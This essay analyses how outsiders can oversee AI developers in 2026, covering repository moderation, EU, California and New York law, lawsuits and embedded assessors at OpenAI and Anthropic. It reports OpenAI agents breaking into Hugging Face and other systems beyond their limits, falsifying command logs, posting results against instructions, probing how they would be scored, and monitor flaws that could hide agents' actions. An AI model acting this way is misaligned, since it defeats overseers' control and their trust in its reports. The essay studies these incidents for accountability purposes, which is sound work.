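Lack of money is probably only part of the reason for weak screening, though. Grok's safety team was reportedly tiny, even though Musk's companies had plenty of money. Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it preferred to let users and authors settle disputes, "intervening only when necessary". That was a choice about how to run the site, and a richer owner could keep it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to welcome as many models as possible, because people need chips to run them.

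A richer owner could plausibly screen better, but that is little evidence that Nvidia will. A commitment from Nvidia to test every model above a certain level of ability, and to publish how many it tested and restricted, would be much more convincing than a general promise about safety.

The opposite worry is that Nvidia would be slow to remove its own models, because it would be judging complaints against products it had paid to develop and wanted people to use. Earlier cases are mixed. X was slow to remove sexualised images made by its own company's chatbot, but Microsoft, which owns GitHub, withdrew WizardLM-2 from that site within hours.

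The difference may be that Microsoft had found the mistake itself and wanted the model offline. A harder test would be an outside researcher's complaint about a model that Nvidia considered safe and was promoting heavily. Nvidia has no record of handling such complaints on Hugging Face because it does not own the company yet. Nvidia could reduce the conflict of interest by letting an outside body decide complaints about Nvidia's models, and by publishing how long removals take for its models and everyone else's.

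### Duties for developers, hosts and modifiers

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It covers only models that approach the most capable in areas relevant to risk. They sort these models into three zones. Developers can release green models openly, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones.

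Their recommendations spread responsibility across the organisations that handle a model:

| Party | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Filter training data, try to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it, give auditors full access and choose a form of release | Watch public variants and signs of misuse, and apply the lessons to the next model |
| Host | Help to apply the restrictions that a yellow model needs | Check who users are, monitor use where possible and keep documentation available |
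| Modifier | Set up its own process for managing risks | Take on a provider's duties under the EU's code of practice if its changes are significant enough |

The founder of Drupal also proposed a similar principle, that responsibility should follow control. WizardLM-2 shows why one set of duties is not enough. The French company Mistral AI trained the base model for the largest version, Microsoft's researchers modified it, GitHub and Hugging Face distributed the result, and OctoAI ran it for customers. When Mistral trained the base model, it could not have run Microsoft's toxicity test on WizardLM-2, which did not exist yet.

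The duties of hosts are the least developed part. Tse and colleagues describe repositories as the place where "oversight actually happens" and expect them to take over identity checks and monitoring from the developer. Hugging Face's default gate asks only for a username and email address. A repository can see who downloads a model, but not what they do with it on their own computers. A company such as OctoAI, which runs models on its own servers, can see and block requests, so it could reasonably have stricter duties.

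Strict identity checks could also exclude researchers who need anonymity or people without the right documents, and a criminal might find the model on another site. Tse and colleagues recommend restrictions for yellow models only, which seems proportionate. They give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.AI itself, and the framework does not include the test results.

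Z.AI benefits if hosts and modifiers share these duties, and the framework does not assign responsibility for cases where someone modifies a model to cause harm. But under the framework, developers of open models would accept lower risk thresholds than their closed competitors, which is against Z.AI's commercial interest. The framework is voluntary and sets no penalty for a developer that puts its own model in the wrong zone.

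The framework also leaves out most of what Hugging Face hosts. The deepfake models from Civitai were far less capable than frontier models, so their victims still depend on the site's content rules and on how quickly its moderators respond. For the few models the framework covers, a repository could refuse to list the weights until the developer supplied its worst-case test results. Hugging Face would then have to make decisions it now leaves to authors, but it would not need to test 3 million models.

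## What laws and courts let outsiders see and stop

A law can compel a developer to disclose test results, whereas a developer can refuse a repository's request for them and publish its model elsewhere. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose something about safety, though much of this information goes to officials in confidence. Of the three, only the EU gives a regulator explicit power to take a model off the market. As of late November 2026, that regulator was still at the stage of requesting information.

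### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Llama 4 and GPT-4o both came out before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to them.

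Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists a developer's basic duties: keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 (IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, 2025). Developers use it to list large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not individual pages. A newspaper may therefore learn that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer used.

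Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta declined.

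*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the two main safety documents that a signatory writes. The Safety and Security Framework is a "high-level description" of how the company manages risk. The Model Report contains detailed evaluation results for one model. The company must send this report to the Commission's AI Office when it puts the model on the market, and update it if the model's abilities change materially, for example because the model gains new tools. The company decides what counts as material and sets its own levels of acceptable risk, much as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

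The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exception makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would add little. But OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was minor, and its standard tests missed the fault. The second exception could reward a company that starts looking for an evaluator too late.

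### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps:

1. **Request information.** It can demand documents and other information that show whether a developer complies.
2. **Evaluate the model.** It can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
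3. **Request measures.** It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* adds that the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

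None of these steps requires a developer to wait for approval before a launch. A recall would also do little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks. The number of companies without a summary a year after the duty to publish one began suggests that the duty had little effect before the Commission could enforce it.

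In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews).

The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report cannot help with incidents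 that the developer has not noticed, and Virkkunen added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

A Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a step could lead to a court case over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover escaped test agents. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

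The official's reading would let the Commission respond to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would do less to prevent one, because the developer's duties would begin only after the test had gone wrong. Kwon and Casper argue more broadly that the Act covers internal use. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and a model that staff use for commercial work is no longer only a research project. Their reading seems reasonable, but no court has tested it in the cases they discuss.

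### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper find the two laws' provisions nearly identical. Both laws place their main duties on large developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Training-data summary | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
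| Confidential documents | Safety framework and Model Report, for the AI Office | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, for state officials | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, for state officials |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
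| Internal use | Disputed | Covered, with an undefined threshold of "extensive" use | Covered, with an undefined threshold of "extensive" use |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No approval needed | No approval needed, but developers must register |

The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

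The quarterly summaries are the most unusual part of the state laws, because they cover models that the public may never see. But the states don't receive the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to verify the summaries. A model that staff keep modifying can also change a lot in the three months between summaries. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to disclose.

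Officials will be able to see from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. California's law does not identify the companies for them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An auditor could compare a company's summary with its records, which California officials cannot routinely do. But an annual audit will usually come after the releases it examines, so it is better suited to finding bad decisions than preventing them.

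Two California bills also concern outside checks. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used that certification as a defence in some injury lawsuits. This defence might have encouraged developers to accept outside checks, but it could also have weakened lawsuits, which are one of the few ways to obtain a company's internal records. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

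Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a judge blocks them. An override without a federal replacement would remove the duties these laws impose, though companies have a fair complaint about following several sets of rules. An override may have become less likely. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI.

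The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would go much further than the state laws. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request, and prohibit them from releasing a model if they did not comply. Kwon and Casper point out that the prohibition would not affect a model that never leaves the company.

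### Three cases under these rules

Llama 4 came out before any of these laws applied to it. If a developer now submitted one version to a leaderboard and released another, the EU's AI Office would receive a Model Report on the released version, provided that the model posed systemic risk and the developer followed the Code. California would require a public report on the released version too. But these reports concern severe risks, which have little to do with a chatbot's popularity with voters. SB 53 also does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as a release. Meta could therefore probably have tested its 27 private variants on LMArena without reporting any of them.

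GPT-6.1 Astra would also have left few records under these laws. The EU's Model Report and California's public report are due when a model is released, and OpenAI cancelled this release. If staff had used the model extensively, OpenAI would have had to cover it in a confidential summary for California, and from 2027 for New York, but the summary need not contain test scores. The Commission could ask for more because OpenAI announced the cancellation, but it would not know to ask about a model that a company cancelled without an announcement.

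A law could close part of this gap by requiring the developer to include a cancelled model's results in the report on its successor. With such a law, regulators could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public cannot do. The burden would be small because the developer already has the results.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows a different problem. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August 2026 but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. If the incident had qualified under each law, and each law had been in force, the deadlines would have been much earlier:

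- 15 August in New York (72 hours);
- 17 August under the EU's Code (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach);
- 27 August in California (15 days).

The Medicare case probably did not qualify under California's SB 53, which mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. There were no reports of such harm. The EU's rules might not have applied either, since the agent was under evaluation and the portal was in Australia.

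These duties require a developer to inform its regulator, but not the owner of the system that its model entered. Even if the developer had reported promptly, California could have had a complete account while the portal stayed open to attack.

OpenAI's long-horizon model, which posted results on a public website against its instructions, fits the state laws better. Those laws require developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. OpenAI could still argue that it was not using the model extensively, because only a limited number of staff had access.

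### Protection for employees who speak up

When a company has the only logs, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a report is false. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

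The definition of a protected employee in California's SB 53 leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as product engineers. The law protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not leaks to the press. The OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the takeover of a German wiki site would therefore probably have had little protection, even if they worked on safety.

People who work with AI developers can securely report possible violations through the EU AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting concerns. That channel could partly replace the check that is missing when a developer sells its own model, because business customers can now report a concern without confronting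 their supplier.

### Lawsuits and what they can uncover

Courts usually get involved after someone has been harmed, but they can demand records that no safety law requires a company to publish. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son's plans, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week in May 2024 to launch before a Google product. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, with similar claims about rushed testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death.

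These lawsuits concern the original release of GPT-4o as well as its later behaviour, so they could reveal much more than OpenAI's review of the sycophantic update. Discovery in a US civil case lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The families' lawyers can ask for the testing schedule, drafts of the results and staff messages, and can ask who approved the launch and whether anyone objected.

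Discovery in a lawsuit can force a developer to hand over extensive records. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this threatened its users' privacy, which is a real risk of this kind of disclosure.

The public may still see little of what the lawyers find. Judges often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a trial. Even if the families prove that OpenAI cut its testing short, they must also show that this or another failure by the company contributed to the harm. A court might find that the tests were poor but that better ones would not have prevented the harm.

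A lawsuit can lead to compensation and sometimes to a court-ordered change to a product, but it is a slow way to stop a release. The Raines sued 15 months after GPT-4o's launch. Lawsuits probably have more influence on the next release decision, because managers who know that a judge may read the test results have a reason to take them seriously, though they may also be tempted to write less down.

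### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand documents and testimony before accusing anyone of breaking the law, without waiting for an injured person to sue.

The FTC's main consumer protection power covers unfair or deceptive business practices. That power may suit a case like Llama 4 better than the AI safety laws do, because a company that advertises one model's score to promote another could mislead customers. It could also cover false claims about safety tests. The FTC would have less reason to act over a cancelled model that no customer had seen.

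The FTC normally keeps the documents it collects confidential, and the public learns the outcome of an investigation mainly if the agency brings a case or settles. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. That is closer to a forced withdrawal than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though the company had already used the models. The FTC's leaders also answer to a president who has opposed limits on AI, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the agency drops a case for lack of evidence or for political reasons.

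### Cost, expertise and sensitive findings

Companies object that these duties cost money and take engineers away from safety work. The burden is real, particularly if a developer has to describe the same incident differently to regulators in the EU, California and New York. But the heaviest duties fall on very large companies, which already run most of the tests for their own purposes. Charnock and colleagues note that developers routinely publish results on two demanding coding and research benchmarks when they release a model, so reporting results on the same benchmarks for a major internal model should add little work. The objection is stronger against frequent reports that repeat old information, and regulators could reduce this burden by accepting one common form.

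Regulators may also lack the staff to judge what they receive. In the spring, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose risk alerts can prompt an evaluation.

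A shortage of experts is a good reason not to make officials approve every release, since they could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. It is a weaker reason not to require disclosure, because an agency can hire outside specialists to read the reports it receives. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups call for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about evaluation results and computing power, because the EU's strictest duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

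The third objection is that a detailed report could reveal to competitors what a company is working on, as well as help people evade safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a developer discloses a large shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own. They accept that splitting disclosure between public summaries and private reports will not remove every concern, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. Although this is a drawback for the developer, the report is meant to give regulators the chance to object.

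When reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether a regulator has acted on them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California to publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027. Regulators could also publish how many reports they received, how many arrived late and how often they demanded changes, which would reveal very little that a thief or competitor could use.

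## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator that reads a developer's report often cannot tell what the developer left out. Outside assessors embedded in the company could help because they have access to its internal systems, records and staff. Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI mainly test models and their safeguards, while an embedded assessor can also examine how a company monitors the models its own staff use.

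The best-documented example is the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated program would score their test.

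### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the three back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the visits totaled six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

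OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all of METR's records came. METR also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's safeguards and repairs. These limits helped three people finish in six days, but prevented them from judging whether OpenAI should have stopped what the agents did. The investigation also covered only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

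On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates) from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

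That check improved auditability because METR tested OpenAI's selection instead of trusting it. However, METR could only request data, not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not rule out that the agents had altered some records before OpenAI copied them. It also could not question the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had restricted access to after the attack.

The amount of material was a bigger problem. Three people working ten-hour days for six days would have had about eight minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One also failed to make clear that an attacking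 agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models METR identified in the attack, and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying in the analysis, but said it might have missed one. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably its most reliable findings. Its account of the agents' motives depends more on summaries it could not fully check.

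OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR could still tell readers whether the redactions mattered. It stated that, apart from the limit on quotations and any other redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

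METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this dependence, because METR still needs the company to give it access again.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and has legal powers that METR lacks.

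### The September promises and the White House Accord

METR had already tried a similar arrangement at Anthropic. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer.

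On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and he promised an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

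President Trump endorsed the idea in weaker terms on 29 September, when he presented the White House Accord to technology executives at a lunch. CNBC (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that nobody had yet settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or to whom they would report. A company could probably comply by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, which is much less than Altman had promised.

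### The dispute over publication

Outside assessors had worked with OpenAI for years, but OpenAI had considerable control over what the public learned. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reported outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used raw reasoning and other internal information from several developers, but each developer had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed about it.

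After the September promises, the companies and their critics argued about how much of this control should remain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas for assessment and seven principles on 22 September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is standard practice for security flaws, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own rules, because no attacker could exploit that finding.

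An opinion column in Financial Express in November accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting independent scrutiny without letting the assessor decide what the public learns. According to the same column, however, Amodei had argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had called for editorial independence. The disagreement is therefore mostly about confidentiality, since a company that accepts editorial independence can still remove a lot of material as trade secrets.

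CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review, published on 22 October, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued computers stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

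The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had done so in some earlier work. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The review took place before Altman's promise, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats assessors now. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

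The Financial Express column suggests letting companies correct errors and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The public version would still contain the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This seems fair to both sides, although the companies and assessors would first have to agree on a reviewer.

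### Three dismissals

Within about three weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Both men link their dismissal to their contact with outside assessors. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies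 sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI disputes this. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. When the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, the company replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

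Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule that was hard to follow while helping an investigation.

The dismissals could harm later assessments, whatever the reason for them. An assessor unfamiliar with the company depends on staff to explain which records exist and where to look. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is his account, but an employee who saw OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact would have reason to be careful.

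### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, study how AI models behave and how to test that behaviour. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model.

The terms differ considerably. The table draws on accounts by thezvi, ITPro and Mother Jones, and on Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A dash marks a term that none of them reports.

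| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for the later stages of training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | — | Four months | Six weeks | — |
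| Access | Snapshots of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Selected models and snapshots, relevant training data, and monitoring systems | Selected models, the alignment tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Choice of OpenAI staff | — | OpenAI approves contacts, but Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI approves contacts | — |
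| Redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Findings | Two reports | Findings, except results on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None under its standard policy, apart from free credits | — | — | — |

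This is a much larger effort than the August investigation. Apollo is sending six people, who will have almost 30 times as many working days as METR's team had if they all work full time for four months. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site and investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted.

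The scope of these assessments is still narrow. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about.

Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

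- training did not reward it;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough that evidence could contradict them. The third is the hardest to confirm, because a successful attempt might not appear in the logs. METR found that at least 7% of its Hugging Face transcripts contained falsified records of agents' commands. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might hide its changes better.

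Apollo's redaction terms are better than those METR and Redwood had for their monitoring review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious weakness without seeing the evidence.

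The rules are stricter for what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the logs. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

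The rule protects readers from rumours and OpenAI from mistaken claims by a single employee. It works reasonably well for technical facts, which usually leave a record, but poorly for the reasons behind a decision, such as why a manager overruled a tester, because a conversation may be the only evidence. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the only warning came from testers' impressions. If nobody had written those down, an assessor working under Apollo's terms would have needed OpenAI's permission to report them.

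OpenAI also influences whom Apollo hears from. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage most employees with a complaint about their managers from contacting Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

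### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's most concrete step has been to bring in employees of Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for this work directly "given the importance and urgency", though it thinks the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing pilots of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

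Amodei promised more than OpenAI has so far delivered, because he committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement and argued for publication without editorial control. But CNBC did not report how long Faculty's staff will stay, which systems they can see or whether they can publish without approval. OpenAI's four agreements need a lot of improvement, but outsiders can at least read many of their terms and object to them. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

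### Two proposed standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed such standards in January, before any of these visits. It defines auditing as a process in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It recommends that auditors look at the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

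Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best current practice and their recommended minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, but consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable for now. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

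OpenAI's pilots offer some of the access that AAL-2 requires but not the breadth, because each assessor examines only one part of the company's work. Assessors also still have to trust OpenAI more than AAL-4 would allow. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's word that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted, although it noticed no sign that they had been altered.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the findings lapse when those conditions change. This would matter for the October review of monitoring, which described OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical difficulties of auditing better than most but whose organisations could gain work from more of it.

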